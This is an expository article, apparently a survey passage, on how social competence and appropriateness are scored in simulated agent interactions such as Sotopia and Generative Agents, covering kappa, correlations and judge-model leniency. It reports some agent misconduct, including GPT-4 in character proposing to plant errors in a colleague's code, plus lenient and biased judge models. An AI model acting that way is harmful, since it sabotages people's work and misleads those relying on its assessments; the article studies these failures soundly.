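# Scoring appropriateness and social competence in simulated agent interactions

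## What is being scored and how agreement between raters is measured

A simulated interaction is a conversation, or a stretch of community life, that researchers stage on a computer, with language models, people or a mix of both playing the characters. The researchers write an opening situation and give each player (an *agent*) a character and usually a private goal. The agents then speak or act in turn until one leaves or the turns run out. One complete run is an *episode*. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an environment for two-person role-play, limited episodes to 20 turns because people could normally finish the tasks in that many.

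Researchers use episodes to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. Both uses require a numerical score. Anyone can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but if two people haggle over a chair, a human or machine reader has to read the transcript and judge how well each of them behaved. The criteria for that judgment are less obvious than they seem.

### Goals, norms and situations

In an invented episode, a seller has the private goal of getting at least $3,000 for a used car that was once in a crash. The buyer, a stranger, asks whether the car has been in any accidents. The seller says it hasn't, and the buyer pays $3,200.

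A seller who reaches the goal by lying to a buyer about the car gets full marks for reaching it. The seller fails on *norm compliance*, meaning whether conduct keeps to a particular norm, if the norm is "do not lie to a buyer about the car". The seller also scores low on *appropriateness*, meaning how well conduct suits the situation, role and community in which it occurs, because strangers buying cars expect honest answers about them.

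Norm compliance and appropriateness are different things, although they move together in this episode. If the seller admitted the crash, still got $3,200, and then joked about it to a buyer who had just mentioned losing a brother on the road, the seller would have told no lie and made the sale, but the conduct would still be badly misjudged. If the two were instead playing a party game in which everyone knows that sellers invent histories for their cars, the false sentence from the original episode would break the norm as written but suit the occasion.

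Appropriateness also differs from general good manners. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) describes a group of college friends who respond to bad news with a practical next step or a diagnostic question. A newcomer who offers warm sympathy, as most etiquette would advise, may seem awkward in that group.

*Social competence*, the ability to pursue goals with others while handling relationships, information and norms well, includes all of this. Averaging everything into one number would let a good price make up for the lie, so most scoring systems keep some of the parts separate. Zhou and colleagues score goal completion and social rules on different scales. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports task success and, separately, a stricter figure for episodes in which the agent finished the task without any violations.

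### Why appropriateness has no answer key

The fullest argument on this point is in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), a long theoretical paper written mostly at Google DeepMind. It starts with how appropriateness depends on context, including the situation, people's roles and the culture. Talking loudly is fine in the street but not in a cinema. People may mock their own father, but a listener who agrees too heartily has overstepped. The sentence "men should protect women" offends in a culture that prizes equal treatment but is acceptable in one that prizes chivalry. Even in the first culture, a medieval character in a fantasy story can say it without offence. This last example applies directly to simulations, where every agent plays a character.

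Leibo and colleagues argue that an act is inappropriate because a community treats it as inappropriate, and that it would cease to be so if everyone stopped treating it that way. They call this arbitrariness, though the norms can matter a great deal to the people who hold them. One of their examples is a violent religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. Standards also change, sometimes quickly. In an experiment they cite, a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority made up more than about a quarter of the group.

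Some norms, which Leibo and colleagues call implicit, also can't be written down as rules. People in a community agree on when somebody is standing too close in conversation, but nobody can state a distance that applies in every case. An answer key for appropriateness would therefore have to specify the situation, the roles, the community and the date, and it would still omit the norms its writers could not put into words. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a single standard for all settings would be counterproductive, because a system built to please every audience would not please any of them.

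People who know a community can judge appropriateness without an answer key, because members say they can usually recognise a breach of even an implicit norm. One difficulty is deciding what to tell these raters. Leibo and colleagues suggest that raters can work like jurors instead of voters, setting aside their own preferences and applying the rules they are given. This is harder with implicit norms, because a juror needs a rule to apply. A *rubric*, the written list of dimensions, scales and instructions that a rater follows, can define "social rules" in a few sentences, but it has to leave the rest to the rater's judgement.

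Raters can also misjudge what is appropriate because they do not know the situation or the community. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that both human moderators and automated filters flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts, and that drag queens' posts often get high toxicity scores for words that their community reads as playful. A simulation removes part of this problem, since the researchers wrote the situation and can show all of it to the rater, but they cannot give the rater the knowledge that comes from years in the community.

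A high appropriateness score does not mean that an agent behaved morally. Slave-holding societies had their own standards of proper conduct, and an agent could have met all of them while supporting slavery.

### Four ways to produce a score

The most direct method is to have people rate each agent on a scale, but this is slow. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a rater scored both agents in an episode on seven dimensions, using 11-point scales, and gave a written reason for every score. Each short conversation therefore took fourteen scores and fourteen reasons per rater, and several raters scored it so that the researchers could average the results. Ratings can also hide real differences between agents, or show false ones, because raters interpret the steps of a scale differently. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological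 studies*, point out that a gap between two raters' scores may come from how they use the scale rather than from what they saw.

Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids much of that trouble. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models produced them, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar vote to role-played social situations. They spent $132,400 on human annotation and collected 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote.

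Choosing the better of two replies doesn't show how good either one is. The better of two rude replies still wins unless the rater can mark both as poor. Raters can also disagree about whether a pair is tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked an answer. When both people picked an answer, they usually picked the same one.

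A *judge model* is a language model that reads the interaction, usually with a rubric, and returns scores or verdicts. Using one costs very little. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) for the 21 judges tested. If an episode and its rubric total 3,000 tokens, reading a thousand episodes costs between $0.45 and $15.

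A judge can make the same error consistently, and repeating the measurement will not expose it. Norman and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders, so that a judge with no preference for a position would choose the first answer half the time. The rate for one small model, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 percentage points away from half, although its verdicts barely changed when the researchers ran the same test again.

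Finally, the simulation's own code can do the scoring. In NormGym, the program that moves the agents also contains the norm, so it detects every violation exactly, with almost no extra computation. It can do this only for norms that somebody coded in advance. A program can check whether an agent entered a forbidden zone, but it would not detect the joke to the bereaved buyer.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

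When there is no answer key, the reason to trust a score is that it matches the scores of other competent raters. The simplest measure of this is percentage agreement, the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistics for clinical testing, calls it the easiest coefficient to calculate but warns that it may mislead.

Percent agreement is most misleading when the behavior being scored is rare. Suppose 2 of 100 episodes contain a violation, and a judge answers "no violation" every time. The judge agrees with the correct labels in 98% of episodes but misses both violations.

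Cohen's kappa, a coefficient from 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts. Pₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall rate of each verdict. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates for each verdict and adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

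In the example, the true rate of "no violation" is 0.98 and the judge's rate is 1, so Pₑ = (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × 0) = 0.98. Pₒ is also 0.98, so the numerator is 0 and kappa is 0.

A judge that finds one of the two violations and raises one false alarm also agrees with the truth 98% of the time, but its kappa is 0.49. A judge that misses both violations and raises two false alarms still reaches 96% agreement, with a kappa of −0.02.

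*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, compared the judge model Gemini-3-Flash with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 on the measure for file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types of violation, even though raw agreement was high. The paper attributes the low values largely to rarity, which pushes Pₑ towards 1, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. The arithmetic is right, but a kappa near zero still means the data provide no evidence that the judge can find such violations.

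When violations are rare, a good judge can also get a mediocre kappa. If a judge catches both violations among the 100 episodes and raises four false alarms, its kappa is 0.48, about the same as for the judge that missed half of them. With the same error rates on 100 episodes containing 50 violations, its kappa would be 0.96. For this reason, Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

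One partial remedy is to report raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. Its preferred measure averages the share of violations caught and the share of clean episodes passed, so a judge that always answers "no violation" scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. That argument seems right for norms that a simulation can check by itself. For appropriateness, a rater can only be compared with other raters, so kappa or a related statistic is still needed.

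Statistics related to Cohen's kappa can give very different results. Krippendorff's alpha can be used with more than two raters and with ordered scales. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick each category equally often. With two categories, it would give the judge that never finds a violation a score of 0.96, while Cohen's kappa gives 0. The same score can also be labeled differently. A Cohen's kappa of 0.5 is "moderate" on the widely used scale of Landis and Koch, while *Medical Diagnostic Tests* classes it as weak.

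Raw and chance-corrected agreement can differ widely, even for strong judges. On a standard set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that the best judge matched people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Part of that gap may come from ties, because the 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie. It also helps to know how closely human raters agree with one another, because a judge can't reasonably be expected to match them more closely than they match each other.

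### Correlation and constant bias

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so a 7 against an 8 counts the same as a 2 against a 9. For scores on a scale, researchers more often report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores, x and y, follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two raters' averages. The result runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses it for judge models because ratings are ordinal, so the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

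Both coefficients stay the same if one rater adds a fixed amount to every score. Suppose people give four episodes 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. Both correlations are exactly 1, although none of the scores match. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a judge that scores about 0.3 points below people on a 0-to-1 scale. Its correlation with people's scores is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

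A judge that scores every agent two points too high can still be used to rank them, but not to measure how often they break norms. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found four of five judge models systematically lenient, and notes that a lenient judge underestimates the rate of errors, which its rubric was mainly meant to catch.

The remedy is to report the average signed difference between judge and human scores alongside the correlation. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does this for two small judge models, which scored on average 23.04 and 9.54 points above people. Their Pearson correlations with people were only 0.275 and 0.340, so they also matched the human ordering poorly. A signed average can still hide errors, because those in opposite directions cancel. In the Arabic study, the judge Grok 4.3 had an average score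 close to the human average, but it scored some answers well above people and others well below. Only the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, showed this.

Even when scores are used only to rank agents, a judge's bias has to be the same for every agent. If a judge adds two points to one model's episodes and none to another's, it can reverse their order, and the correlation across all episodes may still be high.

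## Sotopia-Eval and its seven scores for each conversation

Zhou and colleagues' role-play environment, Sotopia, has its own scoring system, Sotopia-Eval, which people and judge models can apply from the same instructions. Other researchers adopted both the tasks and the scores, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) still uses them.

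### One episode from scenario to scores

In one of the published episodes, a person plays a buyer and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, plays a seller. Both players see that the seller has six new Samsung Galaxy S8 phones at $650 each and will give a discount to anyone who buys more than one. The buyer is Giselle Rousseau, a 21-year-old art student. The seller is Zane Bennett, a 38-year-old graphic designer. Giselle's private goal is to pay $454, with a penalty for paying much more and a bonus for paying less. Zane's private goal is to get $610, with the penalty and bonus reversed, so no price meets both targets.

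The players then take turns. On each turn, a player can speak, make a gesture or facial expression, take a physical action, do nothing, or leave. Zane asks for $650. Giselle replies that a shop would charge about the same and give a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 and mentions that this is slightly above his target price, which reveals private information to Giselle. Giselle offers $400, arguing that nobody can tell where the phones came from or whether the parts are original.

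Each conversation lasts at most 20 turns. The judge model then gives each character a whole-number score on each dimension, with a reason, as human raters do. The raters can see both characters' private goals, which the players could not.

The players' relationship determines how much of each other's profiles they see. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except secrets. Acquaintances see a name, an occupation, pronouns and some public information, and strangers see nothing.

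GPT-4 drafted the characters and scenarios, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Each of the 40 characters has a personality, a set of values, a decision-making style, one publicly known fact and one secret. The 90 scenarios include cooperative, competitive and mixed ones. Sixty are based on short descriptions from existing datasets, mostly about everyday life, and the other 30 on templates for online bargaining and for finding a mutual friend. The researchers matched each scenario with five pairs of characters whose relationship suited it. Each task combines a scenario, its two goals and one of these pairs, which gives 90 × 5 = 450 tasks.

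### The seven dimensions

| Dimension | Range | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behavior was natural and fitted the character's profile |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information the character gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the character's relationship with the other, and its reputation, got better or worse |
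| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, now or in the long run |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away a secret or a hidden intention |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke moral rules or laws |

The human raters also saw examples showing how many points to give. A free pizza is worth one point of material benefit. A relationship score of 5 means that strangers became best friends, and −5 means that the two will never speak again. On social rules, −10 is for a serious crime, while impoliteness lowers the score only slightly. In one example of bad rating, a character loses eight points for taking more than his fair share of shared possessions.

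The scores for secrets and social rules have no positive values because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline, much as people don't usually get credit for not stealing. A character who meets the baseline gets 0, the highest possible score. A character who resists a strong temptation to reveal a secret or break a rule therefore scores the same as one who was never tempted.

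Some of the scales conflict. The seller in the earlier example who lied about the crash would lose points on social rules. But if the rater counts the crash as private information, the lie keeps the secrets score at 0, and telling the truth would lower it. In one of the raters' worked examples, a character named Eli confesses to an affair, and the rater correctly marks the relationship as improved. The same confession would lower Eli's secrets score.

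Sotopia-Eval has no separate scale for appropriateness. Its definition of social rules includes norms such as not speaking loudly in a library, but its instruction to raters mentions only "moral rules or laws". Raters judge part of appropriateness under believability, where they check whether a character is too polite for the context. They would probably score a badly misjudged joke as damage to the relationship. The scenarios specify a setting and a relationship but seldom a community with its own customs, so raters have to apply whatever norms they think are general.

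### The overall score

The overall score is the plain average of the seven. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4's average scores as a player in 2023 were 7.62 for goals, 9.28 for believability, 3.73 for knowledge, 1.94 for relationships, 0.81 for material benefits, −0.14 for secrets and −0.07 for social rules. Its overall score was therefore:

(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 − 0.14 − 0.07) / 7 = 23.17 / 7 = 3.31

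Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, a project that trained a smaller model on the judge's scores, print the same 3.31 for GPT-4.

In a plain average, a point counts the same whichever scale it comes from. Suppose two sellers each score 9 for believability, 3 for knowledge, 1 for relationship, 1 for material benefits and 0 for secrets. One is honest and gets halfway to the goal, scoring 5 for goals and 0 for social rules. The other reaches the goal completely by lying, scoring 10 for goals and −5 for social rules. Both total 19, which averages to an overall score of 2.71. If the lie also earns enough money to add a point for material benefits, the liar's overall score rises to 2.86.

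The overall score is the mean of the seven scores. The lowest possible value is (0 + 0 + 0 − 5 − 5 − 10 − 10) / 7 = −30/7 (about −4.29), and the highest is (10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 7 = 40/7 (about 5.71). A character who scored 0 on every scale would be 43% of the way up this range.

*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different range, from −25/7 to 45/7, because it lists material benefits as running from 0 to 10. The original definition, the original instructions to raters and the rating form on the project's website all use −5 to 5. The paper refers readers to the original instructions for the details, so this is more likely a mistake in the description than a change in the scoring.

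The average also gives some scales far more influence than others. Believability, goals and knowledge supplied 20.63 of GPT-4's 23.17 points, while secrets and social rules together subtracted 0.21. MPT-30B, the weakest of the four models in the 2023 comparison, lost 0.16 on those two scales, and its total was about ten points lower than GPT-4's. The two scales that deal with misconduct therefore had almost no effect on the ranking, and their small effect favored the weaker model. The researchers warn on the Sotopia website that a single score cannot capture the richness of these interactions.

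### How the researchers checked GPT-4 against people

To find out whether GPT-4 could replace human raters, Zhou and colleagues sampled 222 episodes, 42 of which had at least one human player, and paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to score them. Only 43 of 235 workers passed the qualifying task. The researchers turned away workers whose ratings correlated poorly with their own. This probably made the ratings more careful, but it also means that the human scores partly reflect the researchers' judgment. Two people scored each episode without knowing whether a person or a model had played each character.

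Agreement between the raters was 0.503 on Randolph's kappa, after the researchers had merged each 11-point scale into five bands. With five bands, this means that raters chose the same band about 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.503 × 0.8). The appendix also reports 84.85% "pairwise agreement", which must use a different definition of a match.

The 0.503 is an average of values that vary widely across dimensions. The table lists each dimension's value beside the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores.

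| Dimension | GPT-4 and people, when models play | GPT-4 and people, when people play | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.382 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.714 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.200 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.368 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.746 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | none given | 0.950 |

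All of these correlations are statistically significant except the 0.19 for knowledge. The value for secrets is missing, probably because every score was the same, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate.

GPT-4's scores correlated best with people's scores on goal completion, at 0.71 for characters played by models and 0.78 for characters played by people. The correlation was much lower on social rules, at 0.33 for characters played by models. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relation with the other can account for. For characters played by models, that share is about half for goal completion and 11% for social rules. GPT-4's scores were therefore a fairly good guide to which agents achieved their goals, but a poor guide to which ones broke social rules.

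This contrast is not surprising. The judge has the goal in writing and can easily compare a goal such as "pay $454" with the agreed price, but nobody has written down the social rules that apply to the conversation.

Human raters seem to agree best on secrets (0.95) and social rules (0.746), but nearly all scores there were at or close to 0, which inflates Randolph's kappa. These two values are therefore weak evidence of whether people agree on what a breach is or how serious it is. The kappa for goals (0.382) looks low beside the judge's correlation of 0.71, partly because kappa counts close but different ratings as disagreement. Without a correlation between human raters, it is hard to tell how close 0.71 is to the best a judge could do.

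Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could replace human raters, "with some caution", on some dimensions when models play the characters, but only on goals when people play them. They write that the correlations between GPT-4's scores and human scores fall on every dimension except goals when people play. However, the correlation for social rules rises from 0.33 to 0.42, based on a small number of episodes.

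### The judge's leniency on rules and secrets

More than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores. When they differed, GPT-4's score was more often too high than too low. On most dimensions, its average fell between the lower and higher human scores or close to that range. On secrets and social rules, it was often far above that range.

The average scores for three of the models show how large the difference was. Human raters did not score MPT-30B, and they saw only a sample of the episodes, so the comparison is approximate.

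| Dimension | Rater | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social rules | GPT-4 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Social rules | People | −0.36 | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| Secrets | GPT-4 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Secrets | People | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.37 |
| Goal completion | GPT-4 | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 |
| Goal completion | People | 7.30 | 5.19 | 4.27 |
| Believability | GPT-4 | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 |
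| Believability | People | 7.63 | 6.80 | 4.28 |

People took off five to seven times as many points for broken social rules as the judge did. Because the judge gives whole numbers, its average of −0.07 for GPT-4 means that at most 7 in 100 performances lost points. If the judge took off five points for a typical breach, it recorded between one and two breaches per 100 performances.

The agents sometimes misbehaved. In one episode on Sotopia's website, GPT-4 plays a character who dislikes a colleague and suggests putting errors into the colleague's code so that the colleague will lose confidence and step down. In another episode, Llama 2 plays a prisoner trying to persuade a fellow inmate to confess. It starts by revealing its own character's secret, that she covered up a crime for her brother.

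Because there were so few breaches, the correlation of 0.33 for social rules depends on a small number of episodes. The researchers tried to improve the judge by describing what each part of a scale meant, for example that a relationship score from −5 to −3 indicates a serious decline. The correlation for goals stayed at 0.71, but the one for secrets fell from 0.22 to 0.03. For social rules it fell from 0.33 to −0.59, which means the judge now tended to rank episodes in the opposite order to humans. The more detailed instructions did not fix the judge's leniency, and social-rule scores whose agreement with human ratings can change this much after rewording are not a sound basis for ranking agents on norm compliance.

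GPT-4 as judge was more lenient toward some models than others. On goals, it scored its own play 0.32 points above the average human rating, GPT-3.5's play 1.26 points above and Llama 2's 1.11 points above. The order of the models stayed the same, but GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 shrank from 2.11 points in the human ratings to 1.17 in the judge's. Self-preference (a judge rating its own text higher than the quality warrants) would have widened that lead. On believability, GPT-4 led Llama 2 by 3.35 points in the human ratings but only 1.18 in the judge's.

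Llama 2 was a worse judge. Its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.24 for goals and 0.11 for relationships, and the researchers could not calculate a correlation for secrets or social rules.

### People and GPT-4 on the hard tasks

Sotopia also has a set of difficult tasks, Sotopia-hard. To choose them, Zhou and colleagues estimated the best result any model could reach on a task (the models' average plus three standard deviations) and the worst result GPT-4 might get (its average minus three standard deviations). They kept the 20 tasks with the widest gap between the two. People then played these tasks 40 times with GPT-4 and 20 times with each other, without knowing whether their partner was a person or GPT-4.

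| Player and partner | Goals, scored by GPT-4 | Goals, scored by people | Social rules, scored by GPT-4 | Social rules, scored by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 4.85 | 5.25 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Person with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| Person with a person | 6.15 | 6.05 | −0.10 | −0.45 |

On the judge's scores, people did significantly better than GPT-4 on goals in both settings. On the human raters' scores, only the people who played with GPT-4 were significantly ahead. The transcripts suggest why people did better. As a buyer with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly that price, so further bargaining could only push the price above its target. Human buyers started around $400. When two friends disagreed over what music to play, GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise, while people held out for their own choice. People also used 16.8 words per turn,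 compared with GPT-4's 45.5.

People scored lower than GPT-4 on social rules, whoever did the scoring. Their persistence may be part of the reason. In one of the raters' worked examples, a character loses a few points because he kept negotiating after the other had offered him a pizza and a dessert, when politeness required him to give in. Hard bargaining can therefore raise the goal score while lowering the social-rules score. The evidence is weak, though. An average of −0.60 over 40 performances is a total of −24 points, which three serious breaches could account for, and the researchers do not report the difference as significant.

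Averaging the judge's seven scores hides most of the differences between GPT-4 and people. The averages are 2.59 for GPT-4, 2.68 for people playing with GPT-4 and 2.72 for people playing with each other. The people who played with GPT-4 scored 1.10 points higher than it on goals, but they lost 0.60 points on social rules, which cancelled more than half of that lead. GPT-4's perfect 0 on social rules is doubtful because human raters took points off in the same tasks.

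Later papers give different sizes for Sotopia-hard. Wang, Yu and colleagues give 14 hard tasks out of 90, counting each scenario as one task. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) gives 70 out of 450, which is 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. The most likely explanation, inferred from these numbers, is that the original 20 tasks came from 14 scenarios, some used with more than one pair, and that later researchers ran all five pairs for each. Whether or not it is right, the 2023 figures for people cover 20 tasks and most later figures cover 70, so comparing them directly is unsafe.

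### Later results on the same tasks

In 2023, GPT-4 scored highest on goals (7.62 out of 10), followed by GPT-3.5 (6.45), Llama 2 70B (5.38) and MPT-30B (4.10). Wang, Li and colleagues later tested newer models, with each model playing both characters, and measured 8.19 for GPT-4o and 8.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 6.97, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored only 5.69. Small models trained for these tasks scored higher. *Sotopia-RL* reports 8.31 on the full set, and the best model that Wang, Li and colleagues trained reached 9.08, so there is little room left at the top of the scale.

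These figures are not directly comparable, partly because a model's score depends on its partner. In one 2023 episode, GPT-4 had to find out whether it and Llama 2 had a friend in common. Llama 2 kept ignoring the question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed. A low score may therefore reflect a bad partner, so later researchers often keep the partner model fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues ran one set of tests with GPT-4o as every model's partner and played each task twice so that each side had a turn at speaking first. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 7.91 on goals when playing with itself and 6.71 when playing with GPT-4o.

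The judge has also changed since the 2023 validation, which tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Wang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge and cited the older findings in support. The hard-task goal score of one of their trained models was 7.31 with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, 7.85 with GPT-4o and 8.58 with Llama 3.1 70B. All three judges scored this model higher than one trained by a more standard method, though its score varied by more than a point. Its 7.85 is well above the 5.95 and 6.15 that people got in 2023, but this does not show that the model is better than people at reaching social goals, because the judge, the partners and probably the tasks were different.

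### Lifelong-Sotopia and chains of episodes

Characters in Sotopia don't remember earlier episodes, although most real relationships have a history. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had the same two characters meet in 40 consecutive episodes and remember the earlier ones. The study used only two of the seven scores, goal completion and believability, so it didn't measure whether characters broke rules or leaked secrets.

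They found that GPT-4 as judge overrated believability, mostly late in the chain, when it had a lot of text to read. They suspected that Zhou and colleagues had missed the problem because single episodes are short. However, the 2023 averages already show it in single episodes, where GPT-4 gave Llama 2 an average of 8.10 for believability and people gave it 4.28.

As a remedy, Goel and Zhu gave the judge a checklist of eight faults. These include repeating sentences, confusing one's own identity or goals with the other character's, reciting the private goal word for word, ignoring what the other character said, and talking on after both goals are settled. Each fault takes five points off believability, and the score cannot go below 0:

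believability = max(first score − 5 × number of faults, 0)

Each fault deducts five points, so two faults reduce a perfect 10 to 0, and one mistake by the judge can change a score substantially. For each of the eight checklist items, a person reviewed 50 of GPT-4's passes and 50 of its failures. The person disagreed with 57 of the 400 passes and 72 of the 400 failures, which means about 18% of the penalties in this sample were undeserved. GPT-4 was least reliable at catching characters who recited their goals, where 17 of its 50 passes were wrong.

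When the agents were given the full text of every earlier episode, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all got worse on both scores as the chain went on, and GPT-4o fell the most. They confused current goals with past ones and made remarks unrelated to the conversation. Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics worked and what the agent had learned about the other character. With the summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored close to the maximum throughout, and Llama 3.1 declined much less. The earlier decline seems to have come more from the amount of text than from a lack of social skill.

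Agents could do well in most episodes without using their shared past, so near-full marks did not show that they were using it. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five harder scenarios that depended on earlier ones. In one, a player at a trivia night wants an answer from a friend on the opposing team. A person in this role reminded the friend that they had given hints when the roles were reversed on an earlier evening, and the friend gave up the answer. Across the five scenarios, agents with summaries averaged 6.9 (GPT-4o), 6.8 (Llama 3.1) and 6.6 (Gemini 1.5) for goals, a sharp fall from the earlier episodes, while people kept up their scores. GPT-4o scored 5.9 without any memory, so the summaries added about one point. Some of the agents' fall may come from the direct conflict between the two friends' goals in these scenarios, rather than from a failure to use what they remembered.

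## Rating conduct in simulated towns and group conversations

Sotopia's characters interact in pairs, and each has a written goal, so a rater can check whether the character achieved it. In a simulated town, many agents live side by side for days, and most of what they do, such as having lunch or greeting a neighbor, has no such goal. Researchers usually want these towns to resemble human life, so they have mostly asked raters whether the agents seem human, and less often whether they behave well.

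### Believability in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) simulated 25 agents for two game days in Smallville, a village that looks like a simple video game. Each agent started with a short description of its character and kept a memory stream, a running record of its observations, plans and general conclusions ("reflections").

After the two days, the researchers asked the agents 25 interview questions in five areas: self-knowledge, memory of people and events, plans, reactions to surprises such as a burning breakfast, and reflections, such as which new acquaintance the agent would like to spend time with. One hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and could read its whole memory stream. They then ranked five versions of the agent's answer to one question from each area, from most to least believable.

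The agent gave four of the five answers, each with a different amount of its memory available. A crowdworker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using TrueSkill, a method for ranking players of multiplayer games.

| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with its full memory | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
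| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker playing the agent | 22.95 |
| Agent with no memory | 21.21 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one between the last two. With TrueSkill's default settings, the gap between the full agent and the crowdworker means the agent would rank higher about 88% of the time. Park and colleagues also put the full agent eight standard deviations above the agent with no memory. The standard deviation here is the uncertainty in a rating, which shrinks as more people submit rankings. A gap this large therefore means the order is secure, but the answers weren't necessarily hugely more believable.

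The crowdworkers were also a low standard for comparison. The researchers checked one answer from each worker for coherence and had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers. They did not intend the workers to represent the best that people can do.

The evaluators ranked interview answers, which are only indirect evidence of how the agents behaved in the village. Park and colleagues studied that behavior themselves and found several kinds of misconduct. Some agents walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom because they assumed it held several people, as most dormitory bathrooms do. A few entered shops after they had closed at 5 pm.

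The bathroom mistake shows that believable conduct can be inappropriate. Many people would make the same assumption about a dormitory bathroom, but the person inside would still object. Likewise, a convincing portrayal of a rude neighbor should rank high for believability, because a rater judging whether the character would act that way has no reason to penalize rudeness.

Politeness can also make an agent less believable. An agent named Mei greeted her husband formally, asked polite questions about his day and closed with "It was good talking to you as always". Isabella, who was organizing a Valentine's Day party, rarely refused other agents' suggestions for it, even a professional networking event. Park and colleagues suspected that training the language model to follow instructions had made the agents too polite and cooperative.

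Many later researchers relied on the same kind of judgment. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review of 35 papers, found that 15 relied entirely on subjective validation and 22 used it as their only primary method. The weakest studies asked a language model to rate its own believability. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that human evaluators can overrate the quality of fluent, assertive text, which language models produce easily.

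According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), believability may be enough for a simulation that only has to suggest ideas, but evidence about single agents should not be treated as evidence about the whole simulation. Twenty-five villagers could each behave convincingly while their village's customs and quarrels develop unrealistically.

### Compliance with an agent's own norms

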